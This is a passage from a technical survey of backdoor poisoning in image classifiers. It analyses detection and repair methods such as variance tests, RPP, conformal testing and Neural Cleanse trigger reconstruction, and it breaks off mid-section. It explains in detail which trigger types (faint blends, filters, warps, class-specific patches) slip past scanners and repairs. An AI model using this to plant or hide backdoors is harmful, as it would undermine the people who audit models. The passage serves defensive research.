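A plain white patch blended at 0.7 opacity has pixels at least 0.7 bright, so scaling by 3 makes them fully white, like those of an opaque patch. The scaled images would then be identical at both strengths, and the score could change only where the weaker patch changed the predicted label of the unscaled image. That happens too rarely to explain such a large drop, so the trigger probably had darker parts, or the test scaled the images differently.

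### The variance test

STRIP and SCALE-UP examine one image at a time. Aseervatham and colleagues instead compare many training images that may carry the same trigger. A fixed patch has the same colours in all of them, so the pixels there don't vary from image to image. They look for pixels that both vary little and strongly influence the label.

If a trigger has weight a at some pixel, then across the marked images

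variance of T(x) = (1 − a)² × variance of x.

Adding the constant ap does not change the variance. An opaque patch reduces the variance to zero, a blend at 0.5 leaves 25% of it, and a blend at 0.1 leaves 81%.

The method doesn't need any images known to be clean. It works in seven steps:

1. Train a very small network on the suspect data. It should learn a simple trigger well and ordinary objects badly. For each class, take the 20 correctly labelled images with the highest scores as suspects.
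2. Find the pixel with the most influence on the suspects' label. If its influence is distributed differently in the images of that class with the lowest scores, treat the class as possibly poisoned.
3. Compute the variance of every pixel across the suspects. Keep the pixels that have low variance and high influence as the mask, and take the suspects' average colours there as the pattern.
4. Stamp this pattern on images from other classes. Discard it if too few of them receive the suspected label.
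5. Train a second small network to recognise the pattern, using images from the other classes with and without it. The stamps have random opacities from 0.1 to 1.
6. Run this detector on the whole training set and flag the images in which it finds the pattern.
7. Train a clean model, or repair the poisoned one, using the result.

In the fifth step, the defender stamps training images from outside the suspected class. In an attack with a single target label, all the poisoned images are in the target class, so none of the images the defender stamps already carries the trigger. It therefore doesn't matter whether the trigger is idempotent.

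Averaging the suspect images recovers an opaque patch exactly if they all carry it. For a blended pattern, the average also includes some of the underlying images. If a white pattern at an opacity of 0.5 covers pixels that average 0.45, the recovered colour is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.725, a light grey. Aseervatham and colleagues also observed that blending prevented them from fully recovering the original colours.

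They poisoned 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. They used six triggers: four 3×3 patterns, a cartoon cat across the whole picture, and a smaller version of the cat. They tested all six at four opacities with a single target label. They also tested the four 3×3 patterns with every class as a target, giving poisoned images from each class the label of the next class.

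The table shows the average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are really poisoned with the share of poisoned images that the method finds. A perfect score is 100. The second column follows from the formula above:

| Opacity | Variance left | CIFAR-10, one target | Tiny ImageNet, one target | CIFAR-10, all classes | Tiny ImageNet, all classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
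| 0.1 | 81% | 93.3 | 83.1 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 96.9 | 93.6 | 72.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 98.7 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 0% | 99.3 | 99.0 | 93.6 | 66.5 |

Trigger size and pattern are the same within each column, so they can't explain the trend. Only the triggers in the last row are idempotent, but detection improves steadily towards that row. A second stamp has its largest effect at an opacity of 0.5, yet with a single target the method detects these triggers almost as well as opaque ones, so detection follows opacity rather than the effect of a second stamp. Part of the trend may arise because the small network learns faint triggers less well.

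The number of suspect images also limits the test. If pixel values were normally distributed, an estimate of their variance from 20 images would typically be off by about a third. For a single pixel, that error would hide the 19% reduction from a blend at 0.1, but not the 75% reduction at 0.5.

A blend over the whole picture multiplies the variance of every pixel by the same factor. The method then rescales the variances so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which removes that factor and makes the variance map look the same as it would without the trigger. The method must therefore rely on the pixels' influence on the label. The published scores for blends are averages over all the triggers, so they don't show how much this affects detection.

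SCAn, which looks for two groups of images within a class, did about as well as the variance test on CIFAR-10 with a single target class, averaging 96.1 over the three blended opacities against 96.3. When every class was a target, SCAn failed almost completely, while another method, AGPD, did better than the variance test at opacities of 0.1 and 0.2. Both SCAn and AGPD use ten clean images per class.

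The variance test assumes a trigger that stays in one place and is simple enough for a tiny network to learn. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest that first sorting the suspect images into groups might handle a patch with several possible positions, but they haven't tested this.

### RPP: a guarantee based on the size of the change

RPP adds random noise to a training image and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data so that it learns any backdoor. RPP then makes three noisy copies of each image, records each copy's largest change in any class's probability, and averages the three values. A marked image should have a low score because the trigger keeps the prediction stable. To set the threshold, the defender scores 100 clean images and picks a value near the 5th percentile of their scores.

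With balanced classes, RPP found 98.5% of the BadNets images and 98.8% of the blended ones, with a false alarm rate of about 6%. When one class had 200 times as many images as each of the others, the detection rates fell to 83.3% and 75.5%, while STRIP found only about a fifth of each type.

*RPP* also presents a certificate that doesn't depend on the type of trigger. Let δ be the change that the trigger makes, σ the strength of the noise, p the probability of the target label for the marked image, and q an upper limit on the probability that the noisy clean image gets that label. Let ζ be an upper limit on the marked image's score, which the method estimates with the detection threshold. The theorem states that RPP detects the image if

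‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

By this measure, a faint blend can be larger than an opaque patch. If every pixel differs from the pattern by 0.5, a 3×3 patch has a size of 1.5, and a blend at 0.2 across a whole 32×32 image has a size of 3.2. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the bound is about 1.3, so both are large enough to meet it.

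But the printed proof doesn't establish this guarantee. It assumes that the score is at most ζ and derives that the trigger must be at least as large as the bound. This means that any trigger RPP detects must be large, but RPP could still miss some large triggers. The proof also assumes that noise always lowers the probability of the target label for a marked image, which held for at least 99.6% of the marked images in the paper's tests.

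The bound doesn't include the poisoning rate, although *RPP* describes its certified robustness as depending on that rate. The rate matters indirectly, because p is high only if the network has learned the backdoor. BadNets succeeded only 13.8% of the time when the triggers had a size below 0.8 and 0.3% of a balanced set of handwritten digits was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the images made such small triggers work, but RPP still found 99.7% of the marked images, with 15.9% false alarms.

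The limit on false alarms has a firmer basis. If the 100 clean images come from the same distribution as the clean images under inspection, each image is equally likely to have any rank among the scores, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most 6 in 101, or 5.9%. The measured rates for BadNets and the blend were close to this, but other attacks on the same balanced data had rates of up to 19.6%. One possible reason is that the network was trained on the inspected images but not on the 100 clean ones, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

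### The Conformal Separability Test

Esfandiari and colleagues' Conformal Separability Test compares a model trained on a dataset known to be clean with one trained on the suspect dataset. For each possible label of an image, it computes a p-value under each model. The p-value is the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the image fits the label being tested. A low p-value means the label is implausible. The test flags the image if no label is plausible under both models.

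Take a jet with the magenta square and a threshold of 0.05:

| Label | p-value, clean model | p-value, suspect model | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jet | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Airliner | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The highest number in the last column is 0.02, which is below the threshold, so the test flags the image.

The accompanying theorem states that the test can detect every effective attack, whatever the trigger. But an attack counts as effective only if, by the same p-values, the target label is implausible under the clean data and is the only plausible label under the poisoned data. By definition, then, the two sets of plausible labels have nothing in common. The theorem covers both patches and blends, but not an attack that leaves the original label plausible.

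If the two datasets are independent and the order of the examples in each carries no information (a property called exchangeability), the probability that a clean image has no shared plausible label is at most 1 − (1 − 0.05)², or 9.75%. In the experiments, the suspect dataset was a poisoned copy of the clean one, so the two weren't independent, but the measured false-alarm rates were still far below this limit.

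Esfandiari and colleagues tested 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and 500 marked with their 7×7 patch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01% and a threshold of 0.05, the test missed 6.4% of the marked images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. At 1% poisoning, it missed 1.4% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. It flagged 9.8% of the marked images even when neither dataset contained poison, probably because the patch itself makes some pictures hard to classify.

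They also tried Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters training images so that the model mislabels one particular picture, which carries no trigger. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts. At a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of attacks and had a 3% false alarm rate. They didn't test a blended trigger.

The test requires enough clean data to train a working model, and a defender with that much clean data could use the clean model instead. The test is more useful for someone who starts with a trusted dataset and wants to check later additions to it.

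## Neural Cleanse: reconstructing a trigger and unlearning it

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training set to inspect but can still search the model for a trigger. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues did this with only the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images. They then retrained the model so that the trigger they had found stopped working.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

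If an attacker has planted a 4×4 patch, changing 16 pixels is enough to give almost any picture the target label. Forcing a different label usually takes a much larger change. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest trigger that produces each label.

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern p and a soft mask m, which can take any value from 0 to 1 at each pixel:

T(x) = (1 − m)x + mp

This m combines position and opacity, so it corresponds to the weight a = αm in the earlier formula. The search adjusts m and p step by step to lower

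(penalty for not giving the label) + λ × (sum of m over all pixels).

The second term keeps the trigger small. The search adjusts λ as it goes so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

This gives one trigger size per label, and a planted backdoor should make one of them unusually small. Suppose the sizes for ten labels are 12, 50, 54, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68, 72 and 80. The median is 61, and the median distance from it is 7. Multiplying that distance by a standard factor of 1.4826 gives 10.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest trigger is 49 below the median, so its anomaly index is 49/10.4 = 4.7. Neural Cleanse flags small triggers with an index above 2. If the smallest size were 45 instead of 12, its index would be 1.5 and Neural Cleanse would not flag it.

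This threshold produces false alarms when there are many labels. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, Neural Cleanse found the true target but also wrongly flagged 23 other labels. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels, or 29 on this network, would fall below the threshold by chance. Wang and colleagues consider the false alarms harmless because unlearning the extra triggers reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

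Neural Cleanse tested four networks poisoned for the study with a white square covering about 1% of the picture, and two networks from the Trojan attack, which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The reconstructed squares appeared in the right place but were smaller than the originals. The mask's values added up to 12 instead of 16 for handwritten digits, and to 171 instead of 576 for large photographs of faces. For the Trojan networks, the reconstruction was in a different part of the picture and at most a sixth of the original trigger's size, but it worked about as well.

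### What the size penalty favours

Like the earlier formula, this one covers both patches and blends, but their penalties differ greatly. On a 32×32 picture, the penalty is 9 for a 3×3 patch and 0.2 × 1,024 = 204.8 for a full-picture blend at 0.2.

Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs and found that detection failed once it was larger than 14×14 pixels, where the mask's values sum to 196. A full-picture blend at the usual opacity therefore has about the same mask sum as the largest patch that Neural Cleanse could detect on those pictures. The limit depends on the task. They could still detect patches covering 39% of the picture in the network that recognizes 1,283 people's faces, but only up to 18% for digits.

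The penalty is on the mask's total opacity, so it alone doesn't lead the search to opaque pixels rather than faint ones. One pixel at full opacity adds as much to the total as five at 0.2. The penalty doesn't apply to the colours, so the search can reduce the total by choosing more extreme ones. For example, if the original brightness is 0.5, a pattern of 0.75 at an opacity of 0.2 gives 0.55, and white at an opacity of 0.1 gives the same result for half the penalty. The two triggers aren't equivalent, because the first changes an original brightness of 0.2 to 0.31 and the second changes it to 0.28. A reconstruction can thus work well while having the wrong colours and opacity. If its mask has values between 0 and 1, it also isn't idempotent, even when the attacker's patch is.

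Neural Cleanse sometimes detects blended triggers anyway. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares 14 attacks and 12 defences. For a blended backdoor, it reports an anomaly index of 5.67 on CIFAR-10 but only 1.13 on traffic signs. The opaque patch scored 7.77 and 4.83. The search needs to find only some trigger that works, so perhaps a small, strong piece of the pattern was enough on CIFAR-10. The miss on traffic signs is harder to explain, because Wang and colleagues expected detection to be easier with more labels, and the traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes while CIFAR-10 has ten.

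### Filters and warps

In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested how well Neural Cleanse and other scanners detect backdoors from attacks they weren't designed for. The test set for each attack had 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Most of the models came from TrojAI, a US government competition in finding backdoors, and classified artificial traffic signs on street backgrounds.

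| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | ABS, filter setting | BEAGLE's scanners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, any picture | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Patch, one class only | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Nashville filter | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Toaster filter | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| WaNet | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

ABS looks for neurons that seem to carry the backdoor and searches for a trigger that activates them. In its filter setting, it searches for a change of colours instead of a mask and a pattern. BEAGLE's scanners had an advantage because Cheng and colleagues built them from ten marked pictures per attack, after separating each picture from its trigger.

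Neural Cleanse works well only on the patch that affects any picture. With 40 models, an accuracy of 0.65 means 26 correct answers, and guessing would get at least that many right about 4% of the time. Neural Cleanse's results on the two filters are no better than guessing.

Neural Cleanse also misses a patch that works only on pictures of one class, because it looks for a small trigger that works on pictures of every class, and none exists. Wang and colleagues foresaw this and suggested searching each pair of classes separately. This worked on digits, but it multiplies the computing time by the number of labels.

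The formula also can't describe a warp, because it puts the same pattern on every picture, while a warp's changes follow the outlines of the objects in each one. On a WaNet model, the search therefore ended with a very large trigger. Cheng and colleagues compare such a trigger to pasting a cat onto a picture, which would make almost any network classify it as a cat, even one without a backdoor. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, similarly say that methods miss style-change triggers because they constrain only how the trigger looks in the picture, such as its size.

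But the result of Neural Cleanse can depend more on what the network has learned than on the formula. Zhang and colleagues also poisoned data with WaNet's warp but left out the extra training on randomly disturbed warps. Neural Cleanse then flagged the model at all three poisoning rates they tested, with an index between 2.35 and 6.08. Nguyen and Tran found that such a network relies on pixel artefacts, which a fixed pattern can presumably imitate.

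### Searching without a mask

The search can also fail because m and p are difficult to optimise together. Tao, Shen and colleagues point out in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) that because the formula multiplies m and p, the best value of each depends on the other, and the search can get stuck at a poor solution. Neural Cleanse also leaves many mask values between 0 and 0.1. These values barely change the pixels, but setting enough of them to zero makes the trigger stop working.

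Tao and colleagues remove the mask and search for two amounts for each colour value, one to add and one to subtract. They clip the result to the permitted range, and their penalty pushes each amount towards either zero or the maximum.

This brings the result close to an idempotent trigger, one that changes nothing when applied a second time. Adding the maximum of 255 to any value and clipping the result gives 255, so it overwrites the original as a white patch does. Smaller additions build up with each application, as with SIG. This penalty therefore favours opaque patches with every colour channel at 0 or 255. The method can't reproduce a blend exactly, because a blend also reduces the contrast of the original image.

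The clearest comparison uses a clean ImageNet model, where the goal was to make it label sea turtles as kangaroos. The new method changed 822 pixels and succeeded on 70% of new pictures, while Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels and succeeded on 28%. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, the new method got planes labeled as dogs 83% of the time by changing 39 pixels, compared with 66% and 725 pixels for Neural Cleanse.

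Tao and colleagues call these unplanted triggers natural backdoors and attribute them to biases in the training data, as when a person wears the same glasses in every photograph in a set of faces. A better search also finds smaller triggers in clean models, so it doesn't necessarily make planted ones stand out more. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison across 27 combinations of attack and dataset, Neural Cleanse flagged 16 and the newer method flagged 15. Both missed the blended trigger on traffic signs.

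### How hard the exact question is

A network may still have a trigger even if a scanner finds none. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studied how hard it is to determine exactly whether one exists in ReLU networks, where each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Given the region of the patch, a finite set of permitted pixel values, a target label and a set of possible pictures, the problem is to decide whether some pattern in that region makes the network assign the target label to every one of those pictures.

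Wurm proved that this problem is Σ₂P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class Σ₂P. This class consists of yes-or-no questions of whether some choice works against every possible response, where a computer can quickly check any one choice against any one response.

The proof turns a logic game into a network. The first player sets some of a formula's true-or-false variables, and an opponent sets the rest, trying to satisfy every clause. The first player wins if any clause fails. The pixels under the patch hold the first player's choices, and the other pixels hold the opponent's. The network counts the satisfied clauses and outputs the target label when at least one fails, so a working trigger exists exactly when the first player can win.

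Checking a network's robustness belongs to an easier complexity class. A network is robust on a given picture if no small change to the picture alters its label. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that no polynomial number of these checks can solve a Σ₂P-complete problem. If they are right, a scanner that relies on that many checks would miss some triggers or raise some false alarms. But this applies to the hardest networks, and ordinary ones may be much easier to scan. The theorem also requires the trigger to work on every permitted picture, while a real attacker would be satisfied with 99% of them.

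Wurm leaves open whether the problem is as hard when pixels can take any real value. A pixel could then be exactly halfway between "true" and "false", which the logic game doesn't allow, so the proof no longer works. Wurm suggests that this could explain why searches like Neural Cleanse find triggers that nobody planted. The kangaroo trigger suggests a simpler explanation, that ordinary training produces such patterns.

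The hardness proof covers patches. For blends with a known opacity, the problem is still in Σ₂P, because the marked picture is a linear combination of the picture and the pattern. If the opacity is an unknown real number, as in Neural Cleanse's soft mask, the term (1 − m)x multiplies two unknowns, and Wurm's general argument for membership no longer applies.

### Retraining with the reconstructed trigger

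To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took a sample of clean training images, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them and kept the correct labels. They trained the network on this sample for a single pass, so that it would learn to ignore the trigger. The sample was 10% of the training data, except for the small PubFig set, where they used all of it. They repeated the experiment with the attacker's real trigger and with no trigger at all. The table shows the attack success rate of the real trigger:

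| Network | Before | After, reconstructed trigger | After, real trigger | After, clean images only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| Faces, YouTube | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| Faces, PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

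For the four BadNets models, extra training on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoor, so the stamped images were responsible for most of the unlearning. Truong and colleagues had more success with clean images, but they trained for several rounds. After retraining with stamped images, clean accuracy fell most on traffic signs, from 96.51% to 92.91%. It fell to 92.02% with clean images alone, so the small retraining sample probably caused the drop, not the trigger.

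The defender knows the images are clean, so none of them ends up stamped twice, and whether the trigger is idempotent doesn't affect this kind of unlearning. It could matter if the defender stamped data that may already be poisoned.

How closely the reconstruction matches the real trigger does matter. On the two sets of faces, unlearning with the reconstruction left a success rate of 6% to 7%, compared with less than 2% with the real trigger. A reconstructed blend could also have the wrong opacity, as in the example above. Lin and colleagues showed that a network trained on a trigger at one strength may not respond to it at another, so a network taught to ignore a trigger at one strength might still respond to it at another. Wang and colleagues did not test a faint blend, so the table doesn't show whether this happens.

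Several triggers can share a target label. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, and one run of Neural Cleanse found and removed only one of them. After three rounds of searching and retraining, all nine had success rates below 5%.

Wang and colleagues also tried removing the neurons that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. On Trojan Square, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the model was almost repaired.

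### Do other triggers still work?

Abad and colleagues argue that neutralising the attacker's exact trigger may not remove the backdoor. They average a network's internal representation over clean images and over marked ones, and take the difference as the "backdoor direction". For each clean picture, they then search separately for small changes that produce the target label and also move the picture's representation in that direction. These changes look nothing like the original trigger.

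Two methods repaired CIFAR-10 models without using the trigger. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate the internal attention of a clean network. The blended trigger was the Hello Kitty cartoon at an opacity of 0.2.

| Repair | Attack | Original trigger after repair | New changes after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAN | BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% |
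| BAN | Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| NAD | BadNets | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| NAD | Blend | 7.9% | 79.1% |

Both repairs reduced the original trigger's success rate to about chance, but the new changes still worked on most pictures. Abad and colleagues got the same result after unlearning with the attacker's real trigger. They also tried unlearning the new changes by retraining on the altered pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the changes still succeeded 97.7% of the time for BadNets and 95.7% for the blend, even though they shifted no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255.

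These results show that someone with access to the repaired model can still push pictures towards the target label, but not that the backdoor makes this possible. Unpoisoned networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes computed for each one. Abad and colleagues don't report running the same search on a clean model as a control. They do report an ordinary adversarial attack on the backdoored models, one that doesn't use the backdoor direction. With the same limit of 8 levels, it succeeded 98.2% of the time for BadNets and 97.0% for the blend.

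Moving in the backdoor direction isn't conclusive evidence either. Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as every internal representation that the network gives the target label, which includes those of genuine pictures of the target class. A change could therefore move a picture's representation there without using anything the attacker planted. They say the strongest evidence would be one fixed change that works across many pictures and models, but they leave this to future work.

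In the table, the new changes work better on the models with a blended backdoor, possibly because a small change to every pixel can imitate a faint copy of the cartoon but not an opaque patch. If so, some of their success might come from a weak version of the original pattern. However, the difference comes from one dataset and one architecture, and it disappears in the experiment on unlearning the new changes.

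### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation of why some backdoors are easy to remove. They observed that a network learns a backdoor within about ten passes through the data, well before it finishes learning to classify clean images. They therefore treat training as two tasks in sequence and ask whether learning the clean task disturbs the backdoor.

Their measure of orthogonality is the angle between two gradients, which are the directions in which training would change the network's weights. One gradient comes from clean images and the other from marked ones. At 90°, a small training step on clean images leaves the backdoor unchanged. To see why, write f for the network's output on a marked image, θ for its weights after learning the backdoor, and Δθ for the later change due to clean training. For small changes,

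f(θ + Δθ) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f(θ) · Δθ,

and the last term is zero when the two directions are at right angles. This fits the Neural Cleanse experiments, where a pass over clean images left the BadNets backdoors almost intact.

They measure linearity by adding noise to the input of the neurons most involved in the backdoor and checking how well a straight line predicts the change in output, where 1 is a perfect fit. The table shows both scores after training on CIFAR-10, together with the attack success rates after two kinds of repair. Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean images and then retrains the network.

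| Attack | Angle | Linearity | After fine-pruning | After NAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Blend | 72.6° | 1.00 | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| SIG | 72.2° | 0.77 | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| Lira | 72.8° | 1.00 | 60.4% | 100.0% |
| Composite | 43.0° | 0.68 | 91.3% | 93.9% |

Lira uses a second network to generate a separate, faint trigger for each picture, and the composite attack uses a combination of ordinary objects as its trigger. Zhang and colleagues argue that a high angle lets a defender separate the backdoor from normal behaviour, and that high linearity helps detectors that look for a simple boundary between clean and marked images.

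BadNets and the composite attack fit this account, but the blend and Lira have almost identical scores and opposite outcomes under NAD. The scores therefore describe the backdoors but don't reliably predict whether a repair will work. An angle of 79° is also further from independence than it looks, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would be almost exactly 90° apart. At 79°, the gradients still share some direction (the cosine is 0.19).

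The patch and the blend are close on both measures, although only the patch is idempotent. Changing how the attacker uses the patch has a much larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to respond to the patch only on pictures of one class, the angle fell to about 50°. For one pair of classes, the patch still succeeded 50.1% of the time after fine-pruning and 43.1% after NAD. A network trained this way has to recognise the original object as well as the patch, so the backdoor shares more of its neurons with normal classification.

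## Stamping the whole dataset to cancel a trigger

Neural Cleanse stamps only images that the defender knows to be clean. Suppose a defender has worked out the trigger function T but has no such images and can't tell which training images are poisoned. They could stamp everything: apply T to every training image, leave the labels alone, train a network f on the result, and apply T to every later input too. The classifier they deploy is then

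g(x) = f(T(x)).

Stamping the trigger on every picture in the dataset should stop the network from using it as a cue. This works for a patch but not for a blend. There seems to be no published test of this defence, so the claims in the next three subsections are derived from the trigger formula, except where an experiment is cited.

### Stamping everything with a patch

An opaque patch is idempotent, so

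g(T(x)) = f(T(T(x))) = f(T(x)) = g(x).

For any network f, however it was trained, an attacker cannot change a picture's predicted label by adding the patch.

Satisfying the equation doesn't make g a good classifier, though. A network that labels every image an airliner also satisfies it. If the defender stamps the inputs but keeps the old backdoored network, nearly every input gets the target label because every input carries the trigger. The defender has to retrain the network on stamped images so that it learns to rely on the rest of the picture.

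If the defender stamps the training images but not the inputs, the guarantee no longer holds. Stamped inputs look like the training data, so the network should classify them by their content. Clean inputs differ from the training images, which all have the patch.

Stamping every image doesn't correct the wrong labels on the poisoned ones. If an attacker poisons 500 CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set), drawn evenly from the nine other classes, about 56 of the 5,000 ship images, or 1.1%, carry the target label. That probably does little harm. At a 10% poisoning rate, the share would be 11%, and the network might mistake more ordinary pictures for the target class, with or without the attacker's patch. This problem doesn't arise in a clean-label attack, because the poisoned images have correct labels.

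Stamping also destroys the pixels under the patch. In Gu and colleagues' sign experiments, a yellow square made a network less accurate when it had been trained only on images without the square. A network trained with the square on every image should lose less accuracy. By the covering rule, a plain grey square over the same region would cancel the patch as well as a square in the attacker's colours.

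### Stamping everything with a blend

If the trigger is a pattern blended over the whole picture at an opacity of 0.2, stamping the training set raises the pattern's opacity from 0 to 0.2 in clean images and from 0.2 to 0.36 in poisoned ones. Later inputs are stamped too, so the attacker's pictures reach the network at 0.36 and everyone else's at 0.2. The network can still learn to associate the stronger pattern with the target label.

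Stamping does make the attacker's change smaller. At each pixel it shrinks from α(p − x) to α(1 − α)(p − x), which is 20% less here. But the contrast of the picture itself shrinks by the same factor, and this continues with every further stamp:

| Stamps on every image | Opacity, clean | Opacity, poisoned | Contrast left in the picture | Attacker's change, pixel 100 levels from the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
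| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% | 20 levels |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 80% | 16 levels |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.590 | 51% | 10.2 levels |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.914 | 11% | 2.1 levels |

Blending the trigger into every image fades the existing mark and the picture together, and this blend, T, is invertible. So if a classifier h can pick out the poisoned images in the original data, h(T⁻¹(x)) can pick them out in the stamped data.

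With one kind of preprocessing, stamping has no effect at all. Suppose the training software subtracts the dataset's average from each pixel and divides by that pixel's standard deviation. Write μ and σ for these two numbers before stamping. Stamping changes them to (1 − α)μ + αp and (1 − α)σ, so the network receives

((1 − α)x + αp − (1 − α)μ − αp) / ((1 − α)σ) = (x − μ)/σ,

which is what it would have received without the stamps. Software that uses one average for the whole picture leaves the pattern visible, but a network can easily learn to ignore something that is the same in every image.

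After 17 stamps, the attacker's 20-level change has shrunk to less than half a level, so rounding would mostly remove it. That is too late to be useful, because the full range from black to white has also shrunk to about six levels. Subtracting the blend from every image doesn't help either, because it restores the poisoned images but leaves a negative copy of the pattern in the clean ones, at an opacity of −0.25.

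No continuous preprocessing step can cancel a blend exactly and keep the picture. Suppose a continuous step h gives the same result with and without the blend T, so h(T(x)) = h(x) for every possible picture x. Then h(x) = h(T(x)) = h(T(T(x))), and the same holds for any number of blends. Repeated blending takes any picture towards the pattern p, so by continuity h(x) = h(p) for every x, which means h discards the picture. If the blend covers only one region, h must discard the content of that region, which loses as much information as covering it with an opaque square.

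The same argument applies to a network's output probabilities. If blending in the trigger never changed them, the network would give every picture the same probabilities. But a useful defence only has to work approximately, on real photographs and for one or two applications of the trigger, so training can still provide one even though preprocessing can't.

### Stamping half of the images

A defender might prefer to stamp only some of the training images, so that the network sees the trigger on correctly labelled pictures of every class and learns to ignore it. Later inputs then need no stamp. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the defender stamps a random half, that half will include 250 of the poisoned images on average.

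With a patch, those 250 images don't change. The patch is now on 24,750 clean images and all 500 poisoned ones, so 1.98% of the 25,250 marked images are poisoned. Before, every marked image had the target label. With ten equal classes, about 11.9% now do, compared with 10.1% of the unmarked images, so the patch is almost useless for predicting the label.

With a blend at 0.2, there are four groups:

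| Images | Opacity | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24,750 clean, not stamped | 0 | Correct |
| 24,750 clean, stamped | 0.2 | Correct |
| 250 poisoned, not stamped | 0.2 | Target |
| 250 poisoned, stamped | 0.36 | Target |

At an opacity of 0.2, only 1% of the images are poisoned, so the attacker's original trigger should mostly stop working. At 0.36, all 250 images have the target label. The defender may therefore have replaced a backdoor at 0.2 with one that needs a more opaque trigger.

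It is hard to say how well the network would learn to distinguish the trigger from a fainter copy of it. Tajalli and colleagues' blend worked well with only 150 poisoned images, but their training set didn't also include thousands of correctly labelled images with the fainter copy. If the network does learn the difference, stamping the inputs as well would help the attacker, whose ordinary pictures would then reach 0.36 without any extra effort.

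Random opacities would close this gap. If the defender stamps every image at an opacity chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the clean images spread over that whole range and the poisoned ones over 0.2 to 1. About 1.2% of the images at any opacity above 0.2 are then poisoned, so no opacity occurs only in poisoned images. However, many training images become nearly unrecognisable.

### The nearest experiment

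Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, considered a defender who adds a reconstructed trigger to images that may already carry the real one. They trained a network on German traffic signs with a small square as the trigger and reconstructed it with the Neural Cleanse method. They then measured the attack success rate with each trigger alone and with both. They also tried removing neurons in the last convolutional layer whose peak activation exceeded a threshold:

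| Neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Real trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.91% | 81.61% | 74.36% | 74.36% |
| Peak above 7 | 95.21% | 48.42% | 40.87% | 40.87% |
| Peak above 6 | 91.38% | 42.99% | 35.90% | 35.90% |

The last two columns are identical, so with 12,630 test images, the counts behind them differ by at most about one image. This follows from the covering rule if the reconstruction is opaque and covers the whole square. But Neural Cleanse usually produces a partly transparent mask, so some of the real square may have shown through without affecting the result.

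Adding the second trigger made the attack slightly weaker than the real trigger alone. The two triggers were different, neither was a blend, and Xu and colleagues stamped only the test images. The experiment supports the algebra for overwriting at the input but did not test the effect on training.

### A defender's own trigger

Two published defences stamp every input with a trigger that the defender invents, and train the network to behave differently when that trigger is present. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, and neither defence is meant to cancel it in the pixels.

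Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, call their method NAB, for "non-adversarial backdoor". It works in four steps:

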